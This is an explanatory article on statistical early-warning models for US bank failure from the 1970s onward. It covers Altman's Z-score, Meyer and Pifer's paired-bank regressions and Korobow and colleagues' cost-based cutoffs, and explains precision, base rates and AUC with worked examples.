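# Early-warning models for bank failure since the 1970s, and their lessons for predicting financial distress with machine learning

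## What an early-warning model predicts and how it is scored

An early-warning model for banks is a statistical rule that uses current data to estimate how likely a bank is to fail or deteriorate within a set period, often one or two years. Economists in universities and government began building such models in the early 1970s. King, Nuxoll and Yeager (2005), in *Are the Causes of Bank Distress Changing?*, surveyed the first three decades of this work and found that it all relied on the same technique, which was to compare banks that ran into trouble with banks that did not and look for measurements that already differed beforehand. Machine learning has since changed how researchers search for those measurements, but the technique is still recognisable. Most of the research concerns the United States, which has thousands of banks, many past failures and public accounts for nearly every bank.

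### How a bank fails

A bank borrows from depositors and lends most of the money out. Its capital is what would remain for the owners if the bank sold its assets at their stated value and paid everyone it owes. Take a small invented bank, with amounts in millions of dollars:

| | Before | After loan losses of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 75 | 65 |
| Securities | 15 | 15 |
| Cash | 10 | 10 |
| Total assets | 100 | 90 |
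| Deposits | 92 | 92 |
| Capital | 8 | −2 |

Some borrowers default, and the bank writes down its loans by $10 million. It still owes depositors $92 million, so the loss falls entirely on its $8 million of capital. The bank now owes more than it owns, so it is insolvent. Losses of about 11% of its loans would have been enough to make it insolvent. King and colleagues report that poor loans and low capital, which together caused this bank's insolvency, are the two traits researchers have most consistently found in troubled banks.

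A bank can also get into trouble when depositors withdraw their money. Suppose the bank's loans are sound but customers ask for $50 million in one week. The bank pays out its $10 million of cash, sells its $15 million of securities, and must raise the other $25 million by selling loans quickly. If buyers will pay only 75 cents on the dollar, it must sell $33.3 million of loans, and the $8.3 million loss is more than its capital. A run can therefore wipe out a bank's capital in days, whereas bad loans usually take years to do so.

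The event recorded in the data is usually a bank's closure, not its losses or a run. Tierney and Clarke's *What Is a Bank Failure?* defines failure as a regulator's closure of a bank that lacks the money to operate. According to USLegal's *Bank Failure Law and Legal Definition*, the Comptroller of the Currency decides whether to close a national bank, and the state's banking commissioner decides for a state bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, then handles the closed bank. The recorded failure date therefore depends on when an official acts, which may be well after the bank became insolvent, and a weak bank that a stronger one buys before it is closed is recorded as a survivor.

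### Reports, examinations and ratings

Supervisors look for trouble through on-site examinations, in which examiners read a bank's loan files and question its managers, and through off-site surveillance, which relies on the reports that the bank files. Early-warning models are part of off-site surveillance.

The main report is the Call Report, a standard balance sheet and income statement that every insured US bank files for each calendar quarter. The FDIC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income* requires the bank's chief financial officer to sign it and two or three directors to attest to it. Most banks have 30 days after the quarter ends to submit it, according to the FFIEC (2026) instructions for June, so on 29 July a supervisor may still be using a bank's accounts for 31 March. Researchers outside the agencies can build failure models only because nearly all of the data are public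 (Federal Reserve, *FFIEC 041*). Few of the banks that fail have traded shares or bonds whose prices researchers could use instead.

Regulators widely regard on-site examination as the most effective check on a bank's risks, King and colleagues write, but it is costly for banks and taxpayers. Federal agencies supervise more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. A 1991 statute requires an examination of each bank only once every 12 to 18 months. In September 2026 the agencies raised the size limit for the 18-month cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion of assets, for banks that are well managed and well capitalised, according to the OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026). Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators allow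 more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*, reported the agencies' estimate that as many as 188 community banks may qualify. A bank on this cycle will file six Call Reports between examinations. The shortage of examiners is worst when many banks are in trouble at once, and a model's ranking can then help the agencies decide where to send them.

Off-site monitoring also relies on examiners' visits to banks. Gunther and Moore found in 2000 that examinations are associated with later corrections to Call Reports. Jagtiani, Kolari and colleagues, in *Early warning models for bank supervision*, take this as a sign that examiners act partly as auditors of the data. The accuracy of a model is limited by the accuracy of the accounts it uses, which matters most for the banks with the most to hide.

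Examiners summarize their findings in a CAMELS rating, named after the initials of its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the bank a composite score on the same scale. The system dates from 1979 and was called CAMEL until regulators added market risk on 1 January 1997 (Federal Reserve, 1996). A composite of 5 means that failure is "highly probable", as quoted in Open Risk Manual's *CAMELS Rating Model*.

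Correia and colleagues, whose 2025 research regulators cite in the Federal Register (2026), found CAMELS ratings more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. But the ratings are highly confidential, so outside researchers can seldom use them, and they depend on judgement under rules that can change. On 4 December 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2026), which sets common standards for the agencies, announced a final revision of CAMELS that keeps the six components and focuses them on risks that would materially affect a bank's finances. The revision is a recommendation to the agencies, and OCC examiners will keep using the old version until the OCC adopts its own, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

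### Missed failures, false alarms and the base rate

A model gives each bank a score, and the user picks a cutoff above which the model flags a bank for extra attention. The two possible errors are missed failures, which are banks that fail without being flagged, and false alarms, which are flagged banks that do not fail.

Papers use the older statistical names for these errors inconsistently. Jagtiani and colleagues call a missed problem bank a "Type-1" error and also a "false positive", presumably because the model has passed the bank as satisfactory. Other authors start from the hypothesis that the bank is sound, so their Type I error is a false alarm. Machine-learning papers also nearly always use "false positive" for a false alarm. The same pair of error rates can therefore describe a model that misses few problem banks in one paper and a model that misses many in another, so readers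 need to check which banks each rate refers to.

Suppose a country has 10,000 banks and 50 of them will fail next year. The share that fails, here 0.5%, is the base rate. A model that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the survivors would flag 45 banks that fail and 995 that survive, so only about 4% of the flagged banks would fail.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
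| Fail | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Survive | 995 | 8,955 | 9,950 |
| Total | 1,040 | 8,960 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,040 flagged banks, 45 fail. That share is the model's precision, and it is about 4%. For every correct flag there are 22 false alarms, because even a small fraction of 9,950 survivors is a large number next to 50 failures. In general, with *h* for the share of failures caught, *f* for the share of survivors flagged and *b* for the base rate,

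precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the base rate rises to 5%, as it might in a severe crisis, the same model with the same error rates has a precision of 32%. If a researcher tests the same model on 50 failed banks and 50 survivors, it flags 45 of the failures and 5 of the survivors, so its precision is 90%.

Accuracy, the share of all banks that the model classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. The model classifies 9,000 banks correctly, or 90%. A rule that flags no banks is useless, yet it classifies 9,950 correctly, or 99.5%.

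The model can still be useful at 4% precision. Examiners who visited the 1,040 banks on its list would find 45 of the coming failures, compared with about five if they chose 1,040 banks at random. Whether that is worth 995 unnecessary visits depends on the costs of a visit and of a missed failure, so the cutoff should be set by comparing those costs.

### The ROC curve and AUC

Researchers often want to judge a model without choosing a single cutoff. They move the cutoff from strict to lenient and, at each setting, plot the share of failures caught against the share of survivors flagged. The line through these points is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random scores give a straight diagonal, and a good model gives a curve that climbs steeply towards the top left corner, where it would catch every failure with no false alarms.

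The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failing bank has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two banks that later failed had scores of 30 and 8, and four that survived had scores of 10, 5, 2 and 1. These make eight pairs of a failure and a survivor. The failing bank has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

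The AUC compares failures with survivors one pair at a time, so it does not depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing models across samples, but it also hides the problem in the table above. If that invented model's ROC curve consists of two straight lines meeting at its one known point, its AUC is 0.90, which most readers would consider excellent, but its precision at that point is still 4%. Much of the area also comes from cutoffs that no supervisor would use, such as those that flag half the industry. And because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, overestimating every bank's chance of failure tenfold does not lower it.

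### Testing on banks the model has not seen

A model may also score well because the test was too easy. An in-sample test scores the model on the same data used to fit it. With enough candidate variables, some will line up with past failures by chance, which inflates the in-sample score. An out-of-sample test uses banks or years that were not used to fit the model. Testing on other banks from the same years is easier, because those banks went through the same recession or property slump. Testing on later years is closer to a supervisor's task of predicting future failures.

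Jagtiani and colleagues built models to predict which banks' capital ratios would fall below 5.5%. They fitted the models to 477 US banks, nearly all with assets between $300 million and $1 billion. Of these, 26 fell below the threshold in 1989. They then tested the models on 499 banks in 1990. The simplest model, a logit (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes), used only the previous year's capital ratio and the latest change in it. It correctly flagged 30 of the 38 banks that fell short in 1990 and wrongly flagged 92 of the 461 that did not.

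Those counts give a precision of 25%, with a base rate of nearly 8%. At the invented example's base rate of 0.5%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%. The model's accuracy was 80%, compared with 92% for flagging no banks at all. A larger logit, with 16 variables selected from 42, was worse at finding the troubled banks of 1990. With only 26 troubled banks to learn from, its extra variables probably captured chance patterns in the 1989 data as much as lasting ones.

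### Failure, downgrade and crisis

Jagtiani and colleagues chose to predict capital shortfalls, which are milder than failure, to catch distress early. They note that the agencies' own models predict either a bank's failure or a downgrade of its CAMELS rating. Both kinds are called early-warning models, and so are models of national banking crises, but a result for one of these targets is weak evidence about the others.

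Bank failure is the most clearly recorded outcome because it is public and has a date, but it is rare. In 2003, Jagtiani and colleagues used data from 1988–90 because more recent years had too few problem banks.

Downgrades, typically from a rating of 1 or 2 to a 3 or worse, are usually more common than failures in calm years, which gives a model more to learn from. But a downgrade requires an examination and depends on the standards examiners apply. A proposal published in the Federal Register in May 2026 would generally reserve a management rating of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create material financial risk. If the agencies adopt such a rule, a model fitted to downgrades from 2000 to 2025 will be predicting ratings under outdated standards.

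A downgrade also changes how a bank behaves. A 2017 study by Kupiec and colleagues, cited in the same notice, found that downgraded banks had substantially lower loan growth. Examiners may push a flagged bank to raise capital or stop risky lending, and the bank may survive because of it. A failure model's data would still count that bank as a false alarm. In a real version of the table, some of the 995 false alarms would be banks that supervision had saved, and nobody could tell how many from the counts alone.

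A model of national banking crises makes a prediction for a country in a given year, usually from variables such as credit growth and house prices instead of one bank's accounts. Researchers have to decide which episodes count as crises, and there have been a few hundred at most. National crises and individual bank failures do not always occur together. A country can have a severe crisis with very few closures if its government rescues the largest banks. In the United States, a handful of small banks fail in many years when the system as a whole is healthy.

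## The first models of company and bank failure, 1966 to 1970

Researchers were comparing the accounts of failed and surviving banks long before they had computers, but at first they learned little from it. Secrist's *National bank failures and non-failures* (1938) compared national banks that had closed with others that had stayed open. Paul Meyer and Howard Pifer, two economists who returned to the problem in 1970, reported that simple ratios could not separate Secrist's two groups.

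Much better data have since shown that the ratios did carry information about failure. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, examined 2,887 national banks that failed between 1863 and 1934. Five years before failure, these banks already had, on average, less capital, weaker retained earnings, more bad loans and more expensive funding than survivors, and the gaps widened each year. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because with thousands of banks a researcher can measure a small difference between averages precisely even if many failing banks look healthier than many survivors. A supervisor has to judge one bank at a time, and so needs the two groups to overlap as little as possible. Researchers building models in the late 1960s tried to reduce this overlap, first by finding the best single ratio and then by combining several.

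### Beaver's single ratios

William Beaver, an accounting researcher, published *Financial Ratios as Predictors of Failure* in 1966. He paired each of 79 failed companies, none of them banks, with a surviving company of similar size in the same industry, so that differences in their ratios would not simply reflect differences in size or industry. He counted a company as failed if it went bankrupt, defaulted on its bonds, overdrew its bank account or skipped a dividend on its preferred stock.

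Beaver tested 30 ratios, one at a time. For each, he sorted the companies from lowest to highest and chose the cutoff that misclassified the fewest. A cutoff chosen this way will look more accurate than it is on the companies used to choose it, so he randomly split the sample in half and tested the cutoff from each half on the other.

Cash flow divided by total debt was the most accurate ratio, misclassifying 13% of companies one year before failure and 22% five years before. One year ahead, it missed 22% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the survivors; five years ahead, it missed 42% and wrongly flagged 4%. Many of the companies that later failed looked sound until quite late.

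Beaver later returned to the question with Maureen McNichols and Jung-Wu Rhie, using return on assets, cash flow to liabilities, and liabilities to assets. They found that the predictive value of such ratios had not declined significantly over 40 years, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why You Shouldn't Discount Financial Statements*.

### Discriminant analysis and the Z-score

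Beaver doubted that combining ratios would help much, but a discussant of his paper recommended trying it. Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, did so in *Financial Ratios, Discriminant Analysis and the Prediction of Corporate Bankruptcy* (1968). He objected that single ratios can contradict each other, a point he repeated in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies* (2000). For example, a company with poor profits but plenty of cash fails one test and passes another, and a list of ratios gives an analyst no rule for weighing the two results.

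Discriminant analysis supplies such a rule. It gives every company a single score, a weighted sum of its ratios:

Z = *v*₁X₁ + *v*₂X₂ + … + *v*ₙXₙ

and picks the weights *v* that make the following quantity as large as possible:

(average Z of survivors − average Z of failures)² / variance of Z within the groups.

The fraction is larger when the weights push the two groups apart, which raises the top, and smaller when they scatter the companies within each group, which raises the bottom. Scatter counts against the weights because it makes the groups overlap. The method also accounts for how the ratios move together, so a ratio that looks useless by itself can get a large weight.

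Altman's sample had 33 manufacturers that filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965 and 33 survivors, matched by industry and size, with assets of $1 million to $25 million. He knew that average ratios shift over 20 years and would have preferred to fit the model on one period and predict the next, but he did not have enough data. He began with 22 ratios, chosen because they were popular in the literature or seemed relevant, and reduced them to five. He left out Beaver's best ratio, cash flow to debt, because companies did not report depreciation consistently.

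In the form that most analysts use, the result is

Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅.

The averages in his sample show how the five parts work:

| Ratio | Weight | Bankrupt companies | Survivors | Addition to the gap in Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ Working capital / total assets | 1.2 | −0.061 | 0.414 | 0.57 |
| X₂ Retained earnings / total assets | 1.4 | −0.626 | 0.355 | 1.37 |
| X₃ Earnings before interest and taxes / total assets | 3.3 | −0.318 | 0.154 | 1.56 |
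| X₄ Market value of shares / total liabilities | 0.6 | 0.401 | 2.477 | 1.25 |
| X₅ Sales / total assets | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.40 |

Working capital is short-term assets minus short-term debts. Retained earnings are all the profits a company has kept since it began, so X₂ also counts against young companies. Altman defended this by arguing that young companies fail more often. X₄ measures how far a company's assets can fall in value before it owes more than it owns. If its shares are worth $1,000 and its debts are $500, the assets can lose two-thirds of their value.

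The average bankrupt company scored −0.29 and the average survivor 5.02. In the original sample, every company below 1.81 went bankrupt and every company above 2.99 survived. Altman called the range in between the "zone of ignorance". A cutoff of 2.675 misclassified the fewest companies.

The ratio of sales to assets did not differ significantly between the groups on its own, but it made the second-largest contribution to the model once Altman allowed for how widely each ratio varies. This is because it was correlated with profit, at −0.78 among the bankrupt companies. Companies with high sales for their size tended to show lower profits, so a poor profit figure is a weaker sign of trouble at a company with high sales than at one with low sales. Beaver's method of testing one ratio at a time would have missed this relationship.

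### How well the Z-score worked

Altman first scored the same 66 companies he had used to fit the weights. With the last accounts before bankruptcy, which were about seven and a half months old on average, the score identified 31 of the 33 bankrupt companies and wrongly flagged one survivor. With accounts one year older, it identified 23 of 32 and wrongly flagged two survivors. The model did poorly with still older accounts, identifying 48% of the bankrupt companies three years ahead, 29% four years ahead and 36% five years ahead.

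Beaver's single ratio identified 58% of failures five years ahead, compared with 36% for Altman's five ratios together. The samples differ, but so do the methods. Beaver chose a new cutoff for each year before failure, while Altman applied weights fitted to companies on the verge of bankruptcy. A formula built to identify companies in the last stage of decline may not identify those in earlier stages.

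Altman acknowledged that the one-year result overstated the model's accuracy because of sampling error and what he called search bias, which comes from reducing 22 ratios to the best five. There are 26,334 ways to pick five ratios from 22. He compared different sets in numerous computer runs and also used his own judgement, so some of the fit was bound to come from the search.

He therefore tested the model on companies that had not been used to fit it. It identified 24 of 25 other bankrupt companies. A harder test used 66 manufacturers that had reported a loss in 1958 or 1961 but had not gone bankrupt, most of which had had two or three bad years in the previous three. The model flagged 14 of these, or 21%, compared with 3% of the matched survivors. False alarms were thus seven times as common among struggling companies that survived, which are the ones a lender most needs to distinguish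 from companies that will fail.

The model's later record shows the same weakness on a larger scale. In three samples of distressed companies from 1969 to 1999, the score identified 82% to 94% of the companies one reporting period ahead. But by 1999, more than 20% of US industrial companies in a standard database had scores below 1.81. At that stricter cutoff, the model identified 84% of the defaults of 1997–99. If 1% of companies default in a year, those two rates give a precision of about 4%, compared with 97% in Altman's original sample, where half the companies were bankrupt.

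The Z-score could not be applied directly to banks. Most banks had no traded shares, which X₄ requires, and working capital and sales mean little for a business whose main assets are loans. For private companies, Altman advised against substituting book value for market value in the original formula and re-estimated every weight instead. For companies outside manufacturing, he also dropped the sales ratio because it varies so much by industry. Predicting bank failure would likewise require a model fitted to banks.

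### Meyer and Pifer's paired banks

Only 55 insured US banks closed between 1948 and 1965, and Meyer and Pifer used 39 of them in *Prediction of Bank Failures* (*Journal of Finance*, 1970). They paired each closed bank with a solvent one of similar location, size and age, then fitted their equations to 30 pairs and tested them on the other nine.

The pairing followed from their account of why banks fail, which named four influences: local economic conditions, national economic conditions, the quality of the bank's management and the honesty of its staff. Two banks of the same size in the same place and year face much the same economy, so a difference between their accounts should come from their management or staff. Pairing also helped because there were so few closures that the differences between, say, a Texas farm bank and one in a northern city could have hidden any others.

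They worried most about dishonesty. Embezzlement had caused many of the closures, and they expected it to be hard to see in published accounts. An officer who steals $100,000 and covers the theft with an invented loan leaves the balance sheet looking as sound as before. FDIC (1952) recorded that insured banks had filed 608 reports of irregularities the previous year, involving 759 people, 217 of them bank officers. In most banks that had failed because of embezzlement, the person responsible was the chief executive, who was best placed to falsify the accounts.

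Meyer and Pifer took 32 measures from each bank's balance sheet and income statement and entered each in five forms, which made 160 candidate predictors. The forms included a measure's level, its trend over the preceding years, how much it had varied and whether it had lately moved in an unexpected way. Suppose a bank's loans were 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54% of its assets in five successive years and then jumped to 61%. The level is 61%. The trend before the jump was one percentage point a year, with no variation around it. A continued trend would have given 55%, so the unexpected change is six points. A bank that had held 61% in loans for a decade without trouble would have the same level, and only the other forms would show that the first bank's lending had changed suddenly.

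They then used ordinary linear regression on an outcome with only two values. Suppose a closed bank counts as 1 and a survivor as 0. The regression finds the weights *b* in

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

that bring the fitted values as close as possible to the 1s and 0s, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared errors. A bank with a high fitted value resembles the closed banks, and in a sample that is half closed banks the natural cutoff is 0.5. Nothing keeps the fitted values between 0 and 1, so a very weak bank might get 1.3, which cannot be a probability. (Even a value of 0.7 would not mean a 70% chance of failure in the real industry, where closed banks are rare.)

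With two groups, this regression and Altman's discriminant analysis produce the same weights up to a constant multiple, so they rank the banks identically. In practice, they differ in how they test individual predictors. King and colleagues point out that regression readily shows how much each variable matters, which discriminant analysis does not. They suggest that regression was not widely used in this field until the mid-1980s because it required so much computing.

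### Stepwise selection

A regression with 59 predictors and a constant can fit 60 banks perfectly, whatever the numbers are. Meyer and Pifer had 160 candidate predictors, so they used stepwise regression to discard most of them. The computer starts with no predictors and adds the one that best explains which banks closed. It then repeatedly adds the candidate that best explains what is still unexplained, dropping any earlier choice that has become redundant. It stops when no remaining candidate improves the fit by a statistically significant amount. Their final equations used five to nine predictors.

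One year before closure, the equations had R-squared values between 0.57 and 0.74. R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for. When the outcome is 1 for closed banks and 0 for survivors, R-squared also equals the gap between the average fitted values of the two groups. The groups were equal in number, so at an R-squared of 0.74 the closed banks averaged 0.87 and the survivors 0.13. At 0.57, the averages were about 0.79 and 0.21.

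The equations classified about 80% of banks correctly one or two years ahead. At three years or more, the predictors were no longer significant, and the accounts no longer distinguished the banks that would close from the banks they were paired with. Altman's score had also lost accuracy over a similar forecasting horizon.

### Sixty banks and 160 candidates

At the usual 5% significance level, a predictor unrelated to failure has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing related to it. Among 160 such predictors, about eight would pass the test, as many as Meyer and Pifer's equations contained. The expected number is still eight even though the five forms of each measure are correlated with each other. The significance tests reported with a stepwise regression don't account for this, because they are calculated as if the researcher had chosen each predictor before seeing the data.

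The search also inflates the R-squared values. If the candidates had been 160 unrelated columns of random numbers, the best of them would typically have explained about 13% of the variation among 60 banks, and each later pick a little less than 13% of the remaining variation. By this rough estimate, five picks would reach an R-squared of nearly 0.5, and nine would reach about two-thirds. Meyer and Pifer's candidates were related to one another, which left fewer independent chances for a lucky fit, so the R-squared from chance alone would have been lower. Still, an R-squared of 0.57 after a search like theirs is far weaker evidence than the same figure from five predictors named in advance.

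Two of their results suggest that they had found more than coincidence. First, the results weakened at longer leads, whereas a search that turned up only chance patterns should have found about as many in accounts three years old as in accounts one year old. Second, they tested the equations on 18 banks they had held back, and a search over the first 60 banks could not have fitted the weights to those 18. If the equations were right about 80% of the time on those banks too, they classified 14 or 15 correctly. Coin tosses would get 14 or more right only about 1.5% of the time.

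But 18 banks are too few to show how accurate the equations were. With 14 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 94%, so the true rate could have been barely better than guessing or close to Altman's. The study also left out 16 closed banks. If those banks had something in common, such as being too new to have a run of past accounts, the equations may not apply to banks like them.

Pairing similar banks also meant that the model could not measure the effect of features the paired banks shared. Even if banks in depressed farming counties fail far more often than others, each failed bank there is paired with a survivor from a similar place, so location appears to have no effect. The same is true of size and age. Pairing was a reasonable choice for Meyer and Pifer, who wanted to know whether accounts reveal bad management, but a supervisor deciding which banks to visit would also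 want to consider local economic conditions. The Comptroller of the Currency gave causes for more than 2,000 national bank failures up to 1928, and Correia and colleagues found that it most often cited poor local conditions, losses and fraud. The pairing therefore kept the model from using one of the most common causes, and Meyer and Pifer expected another, fraud, to be nearly undetectable.

The equations separated the groups better than the researchers had feared, even though dishonesty lay behind many of the closures. One plausible reason is that an invented loan earns no interest unless the thief keeps paying it, so the bank's income is low relative to its stated assets. An officer who is stealing may also be careless with the rest of the lending. The sample was too small to show which of these signs the equations had picked up, or whether they missed embezzlement cases more often than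 other failures. Later research, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Detection of Insider Abuse and Fraud Among U.S. Failed Banks*, found insider abuse or fraud in 37% of the 1,237 US banks that failed between 1989 and 2015.

Pairing failed banks with sound ones also hid how low the equations' precision would be if supervisors applied them to every bank. The FDIC insured roughly 13,000 banks in those years and about three closed each year, so if the equations had correctly classified about 80% of failing banks and 80% of sound ones, only about one warning in a thousand would have been correct.

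The early discriminant studies shared this problem, which King and colleagues attribute to the method. It assumes that the ratios vary in the same way in both groups, and statistical tests commonly reject a linear discriminant function when one group is much smaller than the other. Researchers therefore used only a sample of the survivors, chosen by matching or at random. No one could avoid this sampling until Daniel Martin's 1977 study, which used a different kind of regression and the seven years of data he had assembled on every Fed-supervised bank.

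## A scoring rule with costs and Martin's logit, 1974 to 1977

Daniel Martin was an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. His 1977 study followed several years of work there on the related question of which banks examiners would rate as weak. Weak ratings were far more common than failures, and about one in nine of the district's roughly 350 member banks received one in 1970–72.

### Reproducing the examiners' ratings

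Supervisors at the time gave each bank a summary rating from 1 (strongest) to 4 (weakest). Stuhr and Van Wicklen (1974), in *Rating the Financial Condition of Banks*, used discriminant analysis to test whether a formula could reproduce these ratings. They compared banks rated 3 or 4 in 1967 or 1968 with banks that had kept a rating of 1 throughout 1964–70. Their eight measures covered capital, profits, dividends, borrowing, size, the cost of premises, the share of assets in loans, and the loans and securities that examiners had criticised.

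The formulas classified 272 of 279 ratings correctly, but three choices made the task easier. Stuhr and Van Wicklen left out banks rated 2, which are the hardest to tell from either group, when they fitted the weights. They used all but one of the 43 low ratings for fitting, which left only one for an out-of-sample test. They also required a clean record up to 1970, which let later information into a model of 1967. Researchers now call this error leakage.

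The results were more useful for banks with the middle rating of 2. Among them, 61 had poor scores, and 17 of these fell to a low rating by the end of 1970. No other state-chartered bank rated 2 did so. The formula therefore had some ability to predict downgrades, although most of its warnings were false alarms. It also depended on criticised loans, which examiners identify during their visits. King and colleagues observe that such data are of little help to a model meant to monitor banks between visits.

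Joseph Sinkey, an economist at the FDIC, studied weak banks much as Meyer and Pifer had studied closed ones. In a 1975 article in the *Journal of Finance*, he paired 110 banks that the FDIC had identified as problem banks with 110 similar banks and applied discriminant analysis to their accounts. The groups differed on average in their lending, capital, efficiency and profits, but many problem banks still looked like sound ones.

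### Six ratios, equally weighted

Korobow, Stuhr and Martin (1976), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Early Warning of Changes in Bank Financial Condition*, dropped the examiners' data and used only the reports that banks file. They also moved from describing weak banks to predicting them, counting a bank as weak if it received a low rating at any time in the three years after the accounts they used.

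Their rule used six ratios. For each one, they took the difference between the bank's figure and the district average and divided it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely banks typically vary. They reversed the sign for the four ratios where a higher figure is worse, then added the six results. The averages and the bank below are invented:

| Ratio | District average | Standard deviation | Bank | Points |
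|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses / operating revenues | 80% | 8 | 88% | −1.0 |
| Loans / assets | 55% | 10 | 60% | −0.5 |
| Business loans / all loans | 35% | 15 | 42.5% | −0.5 |
| Provision for losses / loans and investments | 0.3% | 0.2 | 0.4% | −0.5 |
| Net liquid assets / assets | 8% | 8 | 4% | −0.5 |
| Gross capital / risk assets | 11% | 3 | 11% | 0 |
| **Score** | | | | **−3.0** |

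The provision for losses is the amount managers set aside for loans they expect to go bad. Net liquid assets are mainly short-term Treasury securities and overnight loans to other banks, minus the bank's own short-term borrowing. Risk assets are all assets except cash and Treasury securities.

An average bank scores zero. This one is moderately weak in five respects but alarming in none, so a supervisor checking one ratio at a time might well pass it.

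Equal weights are simpler than the weights estimated by discriminant analysis and avoid one source of overfitting. Six weights estimated from a few dozen weak banks will partly fit the peculiarities of those banks. The choice of ratios can still overfit, because Korobow and colleagues tried many combinations, including a set of twelve they had published a year earlier, and kept the one that performed best. Related ratios also count more than once. Two of the six concern how much a bank lends and to whom, so the score gives lending extra weight.

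They compared each bank with the whole district instead of with banks of similar size and business, because a group of similar banks may all be taking too much risk. This avoided a weakness of Meyer and Pifer's pairing, but by 1983 Korobow and Stuhr had found that larger banks tended to score worse simply because they were larger.

### From a score to a probability

A score of −3 says that a bank is weaker than average, but not how likely it is to get into trouble. To find out, Korobow and colleagues looked at each bank in turn, took all the banks whose scores were within one point of its own, and calculated the share that later received a low rating. They then fitted a curve through these shares:

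P = 0.5 + (1/π) arctan(*a*₀ + *a*₁S),

where S is the bank's score and P its probability of a low rating. The arctangent is a function that levels off in both directions, so P always stays between 0 and 1. Rearranging the equation gives

tan(π(P − 0.5)) = *a*₀ + *a*₁S,

which an ordinary linear regression can fit. Korobow and colleagues admitted that the choice of function was arbitrary and that ease of programming had influenced it.

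The estimates from 1969 accounts and 1970–72 ratings were *a*₀ = −2.7 and *a*₁ = −0.62. The hypothetical bank with a score of −3 would have had a 28% chance of a low rating, compared with 11% for an average bank.

The curves had R-squared values of 0.94 for this period and 0.91 for the next one, 1972–74. These are far higher than Meyer and Pifer's 0.57 to 0.74, but the regression had the much easier task of predicting the share of weak banks in a group. A model can predict that share very well and still be poor at identifying which banks will be weak. Suppose half the banks in a district have a 5% chance of a low rating and the other half a 25% chance, and a model assigns these chances perfectly. Its R-squared is 1 when measured against the groups' shares, but only 0.08 when measured against what happens to each bank.

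The method of grouping made the fit look better still. Two banks with nearly the same score have nearly the same neighbours, so the shares change smoothly from one bank to the next, and almost any smooth curve of the right general shape would follow them closely.

### Setting the cutoff by cost

Supervisors had to decide how high a probability should trigger an examination. Korobow and colleagues counted the cost of each kind of error. A false alarm costs an unnecessary examination, which is more expensive at a large bank. Missing a bank that deteriorates costs many times more, because of the damage a neglected weak bank can do. They assumed that a correct warning has no net cost, since finding trouble early makes up for the cost of the examination.

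These assumptions lead to a general rule. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm, *m* the cost of missing a weak bank and *p* the probability that the bank is weak. Leaving the bank alone has an expected cost of *pm*. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. Flagging is cheaper when *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

If missing a weak bank costs nine times as much as an unnecessary examination, supervisors should flag every bank whose probability of being weak is above 10%. A cutoff of 50% is right only if the two errors cost the same. In a model of failure, the cost of a missed failure, *m*, may be hundreds of times the cost of an unnecessary examination, *c*, so the right cutoff may be well under 1%. The rule doesn't include the base rate because an accurate probability already reflects it.

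Korobow and colleagues found their cutoff by trial. They calculated the total cost of both errors at various cutoffs and chose the cheapest, which was 13% for 1970–72 and 16% for 1972–74. They measured savings against a policy of examining every bank every year, and compared their rule with two simple ones based on the ratings that banks already had:

| Which banks to examine each year | Weak banks caught, 1970–72 | Cost saving, 1970–72 | Weak banks caught, 1972–74 | Cost saving, 1972–74 |
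|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 10% | 95% | 34% | 96% | 14% |
| Probability above best cutoff (13%, 16%) | 87% | 47% | 93% | 42% |
| Probability above 20% | 55% | 35% | 75% | 26% |
| Probability above 50% | 16% | 3% | 27% | −75% |
| Banks that already have a low rating | 26% | 12% | 27% | −75% |
| All banks without the top rating | 90% | 32% | 75% | 8% |

Supervisors who used a 50% probability cutoff would have missed most of the weak banks. In the second period, their costs would have been 75% higher than if they had examined every bank, and they would have done no better than by re-examining the banks already known to be weak. About three-quarters of the banks that received low ratings had been rated high or intermediate in the base year, so existing ratings predicted new trouble poorly.

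Examining every bank without the top rating was a more serious competitor to the model. In 1970–72 it caught slightly more weak banks than the model but required more examinations. In 1972–74, when trouble spread to banks that had looked strong, its saving fell to 8% while the model's stayed above 40%. Many later studies of failure prediction omit such comparisons, so readers cannot tell whether the models add anything to what supervisors already know.

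The model got its results by flagging a large part of the industry. The best cutoffs correspond to scores of about −0.6 and −0.1, so in the second period nearly every bank with a below-average score received a warning. The table's percentages are consistent with 38 weak banks in the first period and 56 in the second. If all banks cost about the same to examine, the savings imply that the rule flagged roughly 150 of the 350 banks in 1970–72 and 175 in 1972–74. Its precision would then be between a fifth and a third, even though weak banks were far more common than failures.

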